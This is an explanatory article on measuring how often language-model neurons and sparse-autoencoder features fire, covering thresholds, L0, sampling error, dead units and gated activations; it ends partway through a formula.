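# Activation frequency: counting how often neurons and features fire, and what the count says about what they represent

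## What does it mean to say how often a unit fires?

The activation frequency of a unit in a language model is the share of a body of text on which the unit is active. A unit is anything inside the network, or attached to it, that gives one number for each piece of text the model processes. The unit fires when that number is above a chosen value and is silent otherwise. A unit with a frequency of 0.4% fires on four of every thousand pieces of text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, use activation frequency to judge whether units are working properly and to guess what they represent.

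### Neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, which contain the model's neurons, work on each token separately.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, plus a constant, to get its pre-activation. A fixed rule, the activation function, then turns the pre-activation into the activation, which is the neuron's output for that token. ReLU, the simplest rule in common use, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies the activation by the neuron's output vector and adds the result to the token's vector. If the activation is zero, the neuron adds nothing, as Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis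 (2023) explain in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, a study of Meta's OPT models. A ReLU neuron is therefore "silent" on a token when the model would compute exactly the same thing without it. Smoother activation functions rarely give exactly zero, so researchers who use them have to choose how large an activation counts as firing.

Some neurons are easy to describe. Voita and colleagues found one in OPT-66B, the largest model in their study, that fires on "school", "schools", "schooling" and a few variants. Many others respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a very small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

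The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to several combinations. This works fairly well because most concepts are rare. Korean text and HTTP requests rarely occur on the same token, so a neuron that responds to both causes little confusion.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists others, such as concepts whose directions happen not to line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example in which a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three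 options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated things. Its activation frequency is 50%, up from 25% when it fired only on A, but the frequency alone doesn't show that it now responds to two kinds of input.

Neurons are still useful to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely, which is about as few units as with the learned features that researchers had developed to replace neurons. The result doesn't show whether each of the 200 neurons has a single clear meaning.

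### Sparse autoencoders

Those learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the internal activations of the first. It takes a vector **x** from some point in the language model, for one token, and tries to rebuild it from a small number of ingredients. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the feature activations **a** and a decoder computes the reconstruction **x̂**:

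$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$$

The W's are learned weight matrices and the b's are learned constant offsets. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is an offset plus a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the size of the activations, and the penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given token. There are usually many more features than entries in **x**. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. One of their features responds to Arabic script, and they found no single neuron that does the same.

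Like a neuron, a feature has a pre-activation, an activation function and one activation per token, so the same method of counting applies to both.

### The count

Run the model over a dataset of N tokens and write down the unit's activation on each. Choose a threshold θ. The activation frequency is

$$f = \frac{1}{N} \times \big(\text{number of tokens whose activation exceeds } \theta\big)$$

Suppose a unit's activations on N = 8 tokens are 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 3.1, 0, 0, 0. With a threshold of 0, two tokens count and f is 2/8, or 25%. With a threshold of 1, the 0.2 no longer counts and f is 1/8, or 12.5%. A frequency depends on the unit, the dataset and the threshold, so a percentage is hard to interpret if the dataset and threshold aren't given.

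The count also discards how strongly a unit fires and on which tokens. Activations of 3.1 and 0.2 count equally if both exceed the threshold, and two units can have the same frequency without ever firing on the same token.

Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature in many public autoencoders, shows a feature from Google's Gemma 2 2B model automatically labeled "references to density in various contexts". The page gives its density as 0.384%, which means it fires on about one token in 260. The page also lists 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. If the density was measured over all of them, the feature fired about 18,000 times.

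Papers use different names for how often a unit fires. Voita and colleagues call it "activation frequency", and Bricken and colleagues call it "feature density". Levinson's *MetaSAEs* (2026), a paper on making features less of a mixture, uses "firing rate". *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, uses "firing probability". These terms all refer to the share of inputs on which a unit fires, though the threshold for counting it as firing can differ.

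Neuroscientists used this quantity earlier, under less convenient names. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015) analyzes recordings from the human medial temporal lobe. It defines a cell's neuronal sparsity as the number of stimuli that trigger a response in the cell divided by the number of possible stimuli. A cell with low sparsity therefore rarely responds, which is the reverse of how most people would use the word.

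Another convention runs the opposite way. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* has an index called lifetime sparseness, computed from a unit's responses r over N stimuli:

$$s = \frac{1 - \frac{1}{N}\,(\sum r)^2 / \sum r^2}{1 - \frac{1}{N}}$$

An s of 0 means the unit is always on, and an s of 1 means it responds to a single stimulus. If a unit is strictly on or off, the fraction (Σr)²/Σr² is the number of firings, and s reduces to (1 − f)/(1 − 1/N), which falls linearly as the activation frequency f rises. For graded responses, s also depends on the relative sizes of the activations. The eight activations above give s ≈ 0.98, close to the maximum, because the 3.1 is much larger than the 0.2. A strictly on/off unit that fired on two of the eight tokens would score 0.86.

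### Frequency and L0

It is easy to confuse how often one unit fires with how many units fire at once. Neuroscientists keep them apart as lifetime sparseness and population sparseness. In work on sparse autoencoders the second quantity usually appears as L0, the average number of features active on one token. A small grid shows how they fit together, with three features, four tokens and a threshold of 0:

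| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 2/4 |
| Feature B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Feature C | 0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3/4 |
| Active features | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | L0 = 6/4 |

Counting along a row gives a feature's frequency, and counting down a column gives the number of features active on a token. Both ways of counting go over the same six non-zero cells, so the totals have to agree. In general, for M features,

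$$f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M = \frac{1}{N}\,(\text{active cells in the whole grid}) = L0$$

The frequencies of all the features add up to L0, so the average frequency is L0/M. This follows from the definitions and holds for any autoencoder on any data, provided both counts use the same tokens and thresholds.

The identity is useful for sanity checks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), the autoencoder has 4,096 features and keeps exactly 32 of them on each token, so the average frequency should be 32/4,096, or about 0.78%, and the measured average matches. Keeping exactly 32 features per token all but guarantees this result, so the match confirms the code but is not evidence about the quality of the features. Levinson's main autoencoder has 20,480 features and an L0 of 64, for an average of 0.31%. The Gemma feature for "density" belongs to an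 autoencoder with 16,384 features and a listed L0 of 78, for an average of 0.48%, so the feature's frequency of 0.384% is fairly ordinary for its set.

The identity does not determine how much each feature contributes to the total. A set with a few features that fire constantly and thousands that almost never fire can have the same L0 as a set whose features all fire equally often. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three kinds of autoencoder, all with an L0 of 32, and reports median frequencies of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10%. The kind with the lowest median also had the most features firing on over 10% of tokens. Neither L0 nor the median describes the whole distribution, so papers tend to print a histogram.

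### Why researchers began to count

A major reason to count how often units fire is that counting takes little compute or human labor. Voita and colleagues studied models of up to 66 billion parameters on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time and recording little more than whether each neuron was active. They did not have to label any text or decide beforehand what a neuron might respond to. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, scored features by hand, which required a person to read examples, form an interpretation and rate it on several scales, for up to 14 points per feature. That is feasible for a sample but not for 131,072 features across dozens of training runs.

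The other reason was that in 2023 researchers had no better measure. They can judge how well training is going for most neural networks by the error on held-out data, but a sparse autoencoder also needs to produce features that a person can understand. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but dropped this measure because it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. Instead, they used a combination of inspecting features by eye, reconstruction error, toy problems with known answers, and feature density.

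In practice they plotted the densities of all features in a run on a logarithmic scale, then looked at how many features the run had recovered and how rare the rarest were. They reasoned that a model probably holds concepts of every degree of rarity, and that rare ones are harder to learn because they come up less often in training. A run that recovered rarer features was therefore presumably finding more of the model's concepts. The histograms often had two humps, and on an informal reading nearly all the features in the higher-density hump made sense and nearly none in the lower-density one did. They cautioned that this evidence was anecdotal and that too much about the distribution remained unclear for it to give a clean signal of progress.

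*Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, calls firing frequency a crucial metric for catching training problems early. It accepts around 10% of features never firing in 100,000 tokens, and aims for fewer than 2% of all features to fire on more than a tenth of tokens. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues went further by adding a training penalty that directly targets features that fire often.

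All of this rests on the hope that frequency shows whether a unit works properly, and that units firing very rarely or very often are the ones with problems. There is some evidence for this, but frequency may be a weak signal for any single feature. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether one can predict which features will reappear when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. Frequency alone scored 0.610, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six statistics from a single training run, combined, scored 0.869.

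Researchers also hope to learn something about what a unit represents from how often it fires. *Features that Make a Difference* treats activation density as a measure of how general or specific a feature is. On this view, a unit that fires on one token in a hundred thousand represents something narrow, while one that fires on a third of all tokens represents something broad, such as a grammatical role or a position in the sentence.

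Researchers can read firing frequency as a sign of how well training went or as evidence about what a unit represents, and the two readings can conflict. If a feature fires on 30% of tokens, someone checking the training run may see a likely defect, and perhaps a reason to raise the sparsity penalty, while someone studying what the feature represents may see a property that many tokens really share. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which studies features active on 10% to 50% of tokens, takes the second view in its title.

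## How is the count made, and how much text does it need?

Several ordinary choices about text can change the measured percentage of tokens on which a unit fires. The amount of text also matters. A hundred thousand tokens are enough to estimate the frequency of a unit that fires on 1% of them, but nearly useless for a unit that fires once in ten million tokens.

### Making the count

The first step is to choose the text. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, a large public collection of varied writing, while Voita and colleagues combined Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems and computer code. The text can differ from the training data. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, some of the autoencoders were trained on web pages from OpenWebText, but their frequencies were measured on 100 million tokens from a different collection, C4.

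The next step is to cut the text into contexts, the passages that the model processes in one go. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used contexts of 64 tokens, and *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) used 2,048. The length matters because many units behave differently at the start of a context, where the model has little or no earlier text to use. Cetin and colleagues found that their models activate far more neurons on the first few tokens than on later ones, and Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only there.

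A neuron's measured frequency can depend on the length of the contexts the text is split into. A neuron that fires only on the first four tokens of every context has a frequency of 0.2% (4/2,048) with contexts of 2,048 tokens, but 6.25% (4/64) with contexts of 64 tokens. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for one of its Gemma 2 2B autoencoders but builds the feature pages from prompts of 128 tokens, so frequencies from those prompts give more weight to early positions than the training text did.

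Then the model runs on each context, and the program reads every unit's activation on every token. Tokens that aren't text, such as padding, should be dropped. Padding is filler, often added to short documents so that every context in a batch has the same length. If half of the positions are padding and a unit never fires on padding, a true frequency of 1% will come out as 0.5%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, leave padding out of their averages. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, pack documents end to end so that no padding is needed.

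The start-of-text token, which many models expect at the beginning of a context, causes more trouble. Voita and colleagues excluded it when they looked for neurons that detect particular words, because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. In contexts of 128 tokens, including this one, a neuron that fires on the start-of-text token and on 0.1% of ordinary tokens will have a frequency of about 0.88%, and nearly nine in ten of its firings will come from a token that carries no information about the text.

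The program only needs a running count of how often each unit fires, so it can discard the activations as it goes. For example, 16,384 features on 4.7 million tokens produce about 77 billion activations, but the program keeps only 16,384 totals. Totals from different batches or machines can be added together. Averaging the batches' percentages instead can give the wrong frequency if the batches kept different numbers of tokens. If a unit fires on 10 of 1,000 tokens in one batch and 10 of 100 in the next, the average of the percentages is 5.5%, but the actual frequency is 1.8%.

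The usual last step is to plot a histogram of the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Units that never fired have to be reported separately, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The low end of the histogram also depends heavily on how much text was counted. In one of Bricken and colleagues' runs, the histogram had two humps, near one firing in 10 million tokens and one in 100,000. Over only 1 million tokens, about 90% of the features in the lower-frequency hump would not have fired at all. Most of the rest would have fired once and appeared at one in a million, ten times their true frequency.

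### Sampling error

A measured frequency is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Suppose for now that tokens are independent, so that a unit with true frequency f fires on each one with probability f whatever happened on the others. The number of firings in N tokens then averages Nf, with a standard deviation of √(Nf(1 − f)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error, and for a unit that fires rarely the factor (1 − f) is close enough to 1 to ignore:

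$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N f}}$$

The error therefore depends on the number of firings, whatever number of tokens it took to collect them. A hundred firings give an error of about 10%, and ten firings about 32%. Here is what that means for a count over 10 million tokens, and how much text an error of 10% would take:

| True frequency | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Relative error | Tokens needed for 10% error |
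|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 32% | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 100% | 1 billion |

In the last row, a percentage error is no longer very meaningful. With one expected firing, there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of seeing none, which gives a measured frequency of zero, and about a 26% chance of seeing two or more, which gives at least double the true frequency.

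Densities on public feature pages are mostly more reliable. Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.987% for a Gemma feature that responds to terms about thresholds and limits. If that was measured on all 4.7 million tokens behind the page, the feature fired about 46,600 times and the relative sampling error is under half a percent. Another Neuronpedia page, built on 24,576 prompts, gives a density of 0.003%, which means about 94 firings and a sampling error of about 10%. Rounding causes a larger error here, since the unrounded density could be anything from 0.0025% to 0.0035%.

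At a given L0, a larger autoencoder needs more text. The frequencies of its M features add up to L0, so a count over N tokens collects an average of N × L0/M firings per feature. The autoencoder that contains the threshold feature has 16,384 features and a listed L0 of 73, so the 4.7 million tokens of dashboard text give an average of about 21,000 firings per feature. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features. If 128 of those were active on each token, the same amount of text would give an average of fewer than 40 firings per feature. Most features would get fewer than that, because a few frequent ones account for a large share of the firings.

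### When a unit never fires

Even if a unit never fires in a sample, the sample size limits how high its frequency is likely to be. The chance that a unit with frequency f stays silent for N independent tokens is (1 − f)^N, which is close to e^(−Nf) when f is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives Nf = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. So if a unit has not fired in N tokens, its frequency is below about 3/N at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

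For the dashboard with 4.7 million tokens, 3/N is about one in 1.6 million. A feature that never fired in those tokens could still fire at nearly that rate, which would be more than 60,000 times in the 100 billion tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their small language model. The 100,000-token check in *Llama Scope* rules out only frequencies above one in 33,000.

The 5% applies to one unit at a time. If an autoencoder had 16,384 features that all fired at exactly the 3/N rate, about 800 of them would be silent by chance. To be 95% sure that no silent feature in the set fires above the bound, 3 has to be replaced with ln(16,384/0.05), or 12.7. For the dashboard, this raises the bound to about one in 370,000. The correction is rarely worth making for a single feature, but it matters for claims about all the silent ones.

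Both bounds apply only to text of the same kind as the sample. A feature for Arabic script will not fire on English text, however many tokens are counted.

### Neighbouring tokens

Tokens are not independent, although everything above assumed they were. If one token is in Arabic script, the next one probably is too, so a feature for Arabic script fires in long runs and then doesn't fire for thousands of contexts. Cetin and colleagues observed that neurons' non-zero activations also tend to be highly correlated within a sequence. Nearby tokens therefore use many of the same weights, and the team designed its GPU code to reuse them from the chip's cache.

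A count over correlated tokens carries less information than its size suggests, and survey statisticians have a standard correction for it. Suppose the text comes in groups of m tokens, and let ρ be the correlation between a unit's on/off values on two tokens from the same group. If the tokens were independent, the variance of the group's total would be m × f(1 − f). Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of tokens adds a further ρ × f(1 − f), which brings the total to

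$$m f(1-f)\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative. With contexts of 128 tokens and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 127 × 0.1 = 13.7, so the dashboard's 4.7 million tokens are equivalent to about 344,000 independent ones. The error on the threshold feature's density would rise from 0.46% to about 1.7%, which still hardly matters, but the difference can be serious for rare units.

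If a rare unit fires b times in each context where it fires at all, then ρ is about (b − 1)/(m − 1) and the design effect is about b. The relative error is then roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of contexts in which the unit fired. For the feature with 94 firings, the error is about 10% if each firing fell in a separate context. If the firings came in groups of ten, they fell in only about nine contexts, and the error is about 33%. The rule-of-three bound also rises, from 3/N to about 3b/N.

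Even whole contexts may not be independent, because several can come from one document. Wang and colleagues measured this dependence for chunks, which are unbroken spans of tokens. They ran adjacent chunks from the same document through the model separately, so that attention could not carry anything from one to the other, and recorded how often a feature fired in both. They then subtracted how often it fired in both chunks of length-matched pairs from different documents. This second rate is about the square of the feature's chunk frequency, so the difference is a covariance. Dividing it by f(1 − f), where f is now the chunk frequency, gives a ρ between neighbouring chunks. Any remaining correlation comes from the text itself, since both chunks have the same subject and often the same style.

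Shuffling helps with part of the problem. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them before training. Without shuffling, a training batch of 8,192 tokens would come from about 33 contexts, and the Arabic feature would be silent in most batches and fire hundreds of times in a few. With shuffling, nearly every token in a batch comes from a different context, so the feature fires at a fairly steady rate, and any check over a short stretch of training is more reliable.

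Shuffling the tokens changes neither the count nor its error, because the number of separate contexts stays the same. Taking fewer tokens from each of more contexts reduces the error. For the pages that display their features, Bricken and colleagues used 100 million tokens with only ten from each context. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect for ten tokens is 1.9, so the sample is equivalent to about 53 million independent tokens. At 250 tokens per context, the design effect would be 25.9 and the sample would be equivalent to under 4 million. Using more contexts takes more computation, since the model still has to process the whole passage that leads up to each sampled token.

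### Tokens, chunks and documents

An alternative is to change what gets counted. One can ask on what share of chunks, or of documents, a unit fires at least once. The answers can be very far apart for units with identical token frequencies. Imagine 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, each cut into ten chunks, and three units that each fire 1,000 times:

| Pattern of firing | Share of tokens | Share of chunks | Share of documents |
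|---|---|---|---|
| Once in every document | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| On 10 tokens in one chunk of every tenth document | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| On every token of one document | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Counting the documents in which a unit fires can separate a marker of document openings from a detector for one unusual text, which a token count cannot do. However, document frequency rises with document length. A unit that fires at random on 0.1% of tokens will fire at least once in 12% of 128-token chunks and in 63% of 1,000-token documents, so document frequencies are difficult to compare across datasets unless the documents are of similar length. Reporting token and chunk frequencies together seems better than reporting either alone, because dividing the number of firings by the number of active chunks gives the average burst size, and with it a rough idea of the design effect.

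Wang and colleagues count by chunk in a different sense. Their chunk-level autoencoders average the model's internal vectors over a chunk, then compute one activation per feature from that average. This differs from checking whether the feature fired on any token in the chunk, because a feature's value on the averaged vector, before the activation function, equals the average of its values on the tokens. If a feature has a pre-activation of +5 on one token and −1 on the other 63, the average is about −0.9 and the feature doesn't fire on the chunk, even though the same weights would make it fire on the one token. Averaging before the threshold favours features that respond moderately to a whole passage. It is a reasonable choice for finding topics, but the resulting frequencies can't be compared with token frequencies.

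### How long a silence counts as dead

Researchers call a unit dead when it has not fired over some window of text, and the length of that window varies by a factor of about a hundred. The fourth column below applies the rule of three to each window. The last column gives the chance that a unit that fires on average once in 10 million tokens would count as dead, assuming tokens are independent.

| Source | Kind of unit | Window in tokens | Silence rules out frequencies above | Chance of calling a 1-in-10-million unit dead |
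|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues | Neurons, during training | About 1 million | 1 in 350,000 | 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | Features | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues | Features, during training | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 37% |
| Voita and colleagues | Neurons, finished models | Over 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 14% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Features, during training | 10 to 50 million | 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 17 million | 37% to 0.7% |
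| Bricken and colleagues | Features, during training | About 100 million | 1 in 34 million | Under 0.01% |

Cetin and colleagues found that over 30% of neurons were dead at their recommended setting, counting a neuron as dead if it did not fire during one training step of about a million tokens. Gao and colleagues reported 7% dead features in their largest autoencoder, but they counted only features that had not fired for about 10 million tokens, a definition they took from an earlier Anthropic paper. A million-token window would probably have given a higher figure, by an amount that depends on how many of the features fire rarely rather than never. Voita and colleagues reported that more than 70% of neurons were dead in some layers of OPT-66B, but noted that these neurons might be unable to fire or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

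The windows also differ in whether the weights change during the count. Voita and colleagues studied finished models, where the weights are fixed and a longer sample can only reduce the number of dead units. During training the weights keep changing, so a silent unit may have been active earlier and may become active again, either by itself or because the training procedure revives it. Wang and colleagues use two windows, for this or a similar reason. A feature becomes eligible for revival after 5 million tokens without firing, and a separate health check covers the last 10 million.

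Features tested on the same number of tokens can also have different numbers of opportunities to fire. Wang and colleagues apply their 10-million-token check to chunk-level autoencoders as well, and their chunks average about 200 tokens, so each chunk-level feature has only about 50,000 opportunities to fire. If it never fires, we can rule out frequencies above roughly one chunk in 17,000, which is a much weaker bound per input than for a token-level feature.

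Over a very short window of text, a count of silent features mostly measures rarity. Chaudhry and colleagues also logged the share of features that were silent within a single batch, but called the measure noisy because it often marks rare features as dead. Their Llama 3.1 8B run used batches of 4,096 tokens, so a healthy feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would look dead in about two batches out of three.

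They also tracked a more useful measure, the recovery rate, which is the share of units silent throughout one window that fire in the next. If the weights have stopped changing, the recovery rate is zero for units that cannot fire, 63% for units that fire once per window on average, and about 10% for units that fire once per ten windows on average. A high recovery rate then means that the window was too short for the units in question. During training the rate is harder to interpret, because some of the recovered units always fired rarely and others have changed.

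## When does one of a model's own neurons count as active?

Zero is the natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, because the neuron has no effect on tokens where its activation is zero. The count at this threshold also doesn't depend on the neuron's scale. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten and dividing its output vector by ten wouldn't change what the model computes. The neuron would still exceed zero on the same tokens, but it would exceed 0.1 on more tokens than before.

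Most current models use smoother functions, GELU and SiLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a paper on recovering a layer's weights from its outputs, gives their formulas as

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both functions multiply the pre-activation by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. Large positive values pass through almost unchanged, and large negative values shrink almost to zero. In between, the output dips below zero, to −0.17 for GELU (at z ≈ −0.75) and −0.28 for SiLU (at z ≈ −1.28). The output is exactly zero only when the pre-activation is, so a count of non-zero outputs would include practically every token.

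Designers gave up exact zeros because ReLU models tend to train a little worse. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and got a validation loss of 2.161 with ReLU and 2.122 with SiLU. They think this is probably because a ReLU neuron gets no training signal on tokens where its pre-activation is negative. When they switched randomly between the two functions on negative inputs and used only ReLU for the last 5% of training, the loss was 2.138. In some of their settings, more than 90% of activation outputs were exactly zero.

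### One neuron, three counts

Suppose a GELU neuron's pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution over tokens. Its output is positive whenever its pre-activation is, which happens on 50% of tokens. Its output exceeds 0.1 when its pre-activation is above about 0.18, which happens on 43% of tokens. Counting outputs below −0.1 as well adds the 34% of tokens with pre-activations between about −1.50 and −0.25, for a total of 77%.

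Now lower the neuron's bias, the constant in its weighted sum, so that the mean pre-activation is −2. The weights haven't changed, and the neuron still ranks the tokens' pre-activations in the same order. The share of tokens with an output above zero nevertheless falls from 50% to 2.3%. The same arithmetic for the other two functions gives:

| Rule for "active" | ReLU, mean 0 | GELU, mean 0 | SiLU, mean 0 | ReLU, mean −2 | GELU, mean −2 | SiLU, mean −2 |
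|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output above 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Output above 0.1 | 46% | 43% | 43% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Size of output above 0.1 | 46% | 77% | 84% | 1.8% | 28% | 91% |

The last column is the most awkward because a SiLU neuron outputs −0.24 at its typical pre-activation here, −2. The size rule therefore counts the neuron as active on nearly all the tokens where most people would call it off, which gives a frequency of 91% instead of 1.5%. Real pre-activations are not exactly normally distributed, but the problem doesn't depend on that.

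Some current models, such as Qwen3, have no biases in their MLP layers. A neuron's mean pre-activation can still be far from zero, because it is the neuron's weights applied to the average token vector, which need not be zero.

### Gated neurons

Gemma, Llama and Qwen models all use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the token's vector instead of one. The first goes through the activation function and becomes the gate. The second, the up branch, stays as it is. The neuron multiplies the two:

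$$a = \sigma(g)\cdot u$$

Here g is the gate's pre-activation, σ is SiLU or GELU, and u is the value of the up branch. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses the product a = σ(g)·u as the neuron's activation. Other papers use "activation" for σ(g) alone, so two published frequencies for similar neurons may be based on different quantities.

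Four invented tokens show why the choice matters for a SiLU neuron:

| | Gate pre-activation g | Gate output σ(g) | Up branch u | Product a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 4 | 3.928 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Token 2 | −1.3 | −0.278 | −6 | 1.67 |
| Token 3 | 2 | 1.762 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| Token 4 | 2 | 1.762 | −1.5 | −2.64 |

The neuron is active on tokens 1, 3 and 4 if we require a positive gate, and on tokens 2, 3 and 4 if we require a product larger than 0.1 in size. Both rules give a frequency of 75%, but they disagree on half the tokens. On token 1 the gate is strongly positive but the neuron's output is close to zero, while on token 2 the gate is negative but the output is substantial and positive.

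Cases like token 2 seem to be unusual. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that the products of gated neurons in Gemma 3 4B are concentrated near zero, with long tails on both sides. The large products fall into two groups, and the gate is positive in both. Within each group, the neuron is selective for a single direction of the input. A count based on size therefore combines two kinds of firing that push the model's output in opposite directions and may occur on different text. Counting positive and negative products separately would distinguish them.

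A program that can identify nearly inactive neurons early on each token can avoid loading their weights from memory, so engineers have tested how well each branch alone predicts whether a neuron matters. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) used Llama 3.2 3B without retraining it and kept only the 15% of neurons with the largest values in one of the two branches on each token. Selecting by the up branch raised average accuracy on eight common-sense tasks by 9.8 percentage points compared with selecting by the gate. Selecting by the gate does worse because it discards neurons with a small gate output but a very large up value.

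Yin and Li then trained the model with the selection switched on. The gate overtook the up branch after about 2.5 billion tokens and led by 1.5 points after 10 billion. When they kept 25% of the neurons instead, the gate started 12.9 points behind and ended level with the up branch. The gate is a poor sign that a neuron is on in an ordinary model, but it can become a good one if the model is trained to use it that way.

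The product does better than either branch alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, kept the 30% of neurons with the largest products on each token. In most of their models this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 3%. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, also found that models tolerate the most skipping when neurons are selected by the product. But they saw little difference between the gate and the up branch in Gemma 3, so the large gap in Yin and Li's tests may not hold for every family of models. The product is an easier choice for counting firings than for skipping neurons, because counting requires running the whole model anyway and using the product adds no computation.

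### A cut-off based on the damage done by skipping

It remains to decide how large an activation has to be. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, compared four rules on gated models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, which they trained with either ReLU or SiLU in the gate:

- Zero: a neuron is active if its gate output is not zero. This works only for ReLU.
- A fixed cut-off: a neuron is active if the size of its gate output reaches a value ε, the same in every layer.
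- Top-k: on each token, the k neurons with the largest gate outputs in a layer are active.
- CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation": a neuron is active unless its contribution is so small that the layer can do without it.

For the last rule, let **n**ᵢ be the vector that neuron i adds to the layer's output, which is its product times its output vector. Let D be the set of neurons whose **n**ᵢ is shorter than a cut-off ε. The error from skipping them all is

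$$\mathrm{CETT} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{n}_i \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{i} \mathbf{n}_i \big\rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons whose contributions point in the same direction, with lengths 10, 5, 0.2 and 0.1. Skipping the two smallest causes an error of 0.3/15.3, or 2%. Also skipping the neuron with length 5 raises the error to 35%. If the limit is 5%, two neurons are active, whereas the zero rule would count four. Luo and colleagues search for an ε for each layer that gives all layers the same error. They then raise the permitted error until the whole model's perplexity on held-out text is 1% higher than with no neurons skipped.

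For any given share of skipped neurons, choosing them by CETT harmed the models' predictions least. In the ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, 61% fewer neurons counted as active under the 1% version than under the zero rule. Because frequencies add up to L0, the average neuron's measured frequency also fell by 61%, with no change to the model. Most of the activations above zero, the natural threshold for ReLU, were small enough to drop together with little harm.

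With the 1% version of CETT, ReLU and SiLU models moved in opposite directions during training. Luo and colleagues fitted curves for the share of active neurons, where D now stands for the number of training tokens in billions:

$$A_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(D) = e^{-cD^{\alpha}+b} + A_0, \qquad A_{\mathrm{SiLU}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

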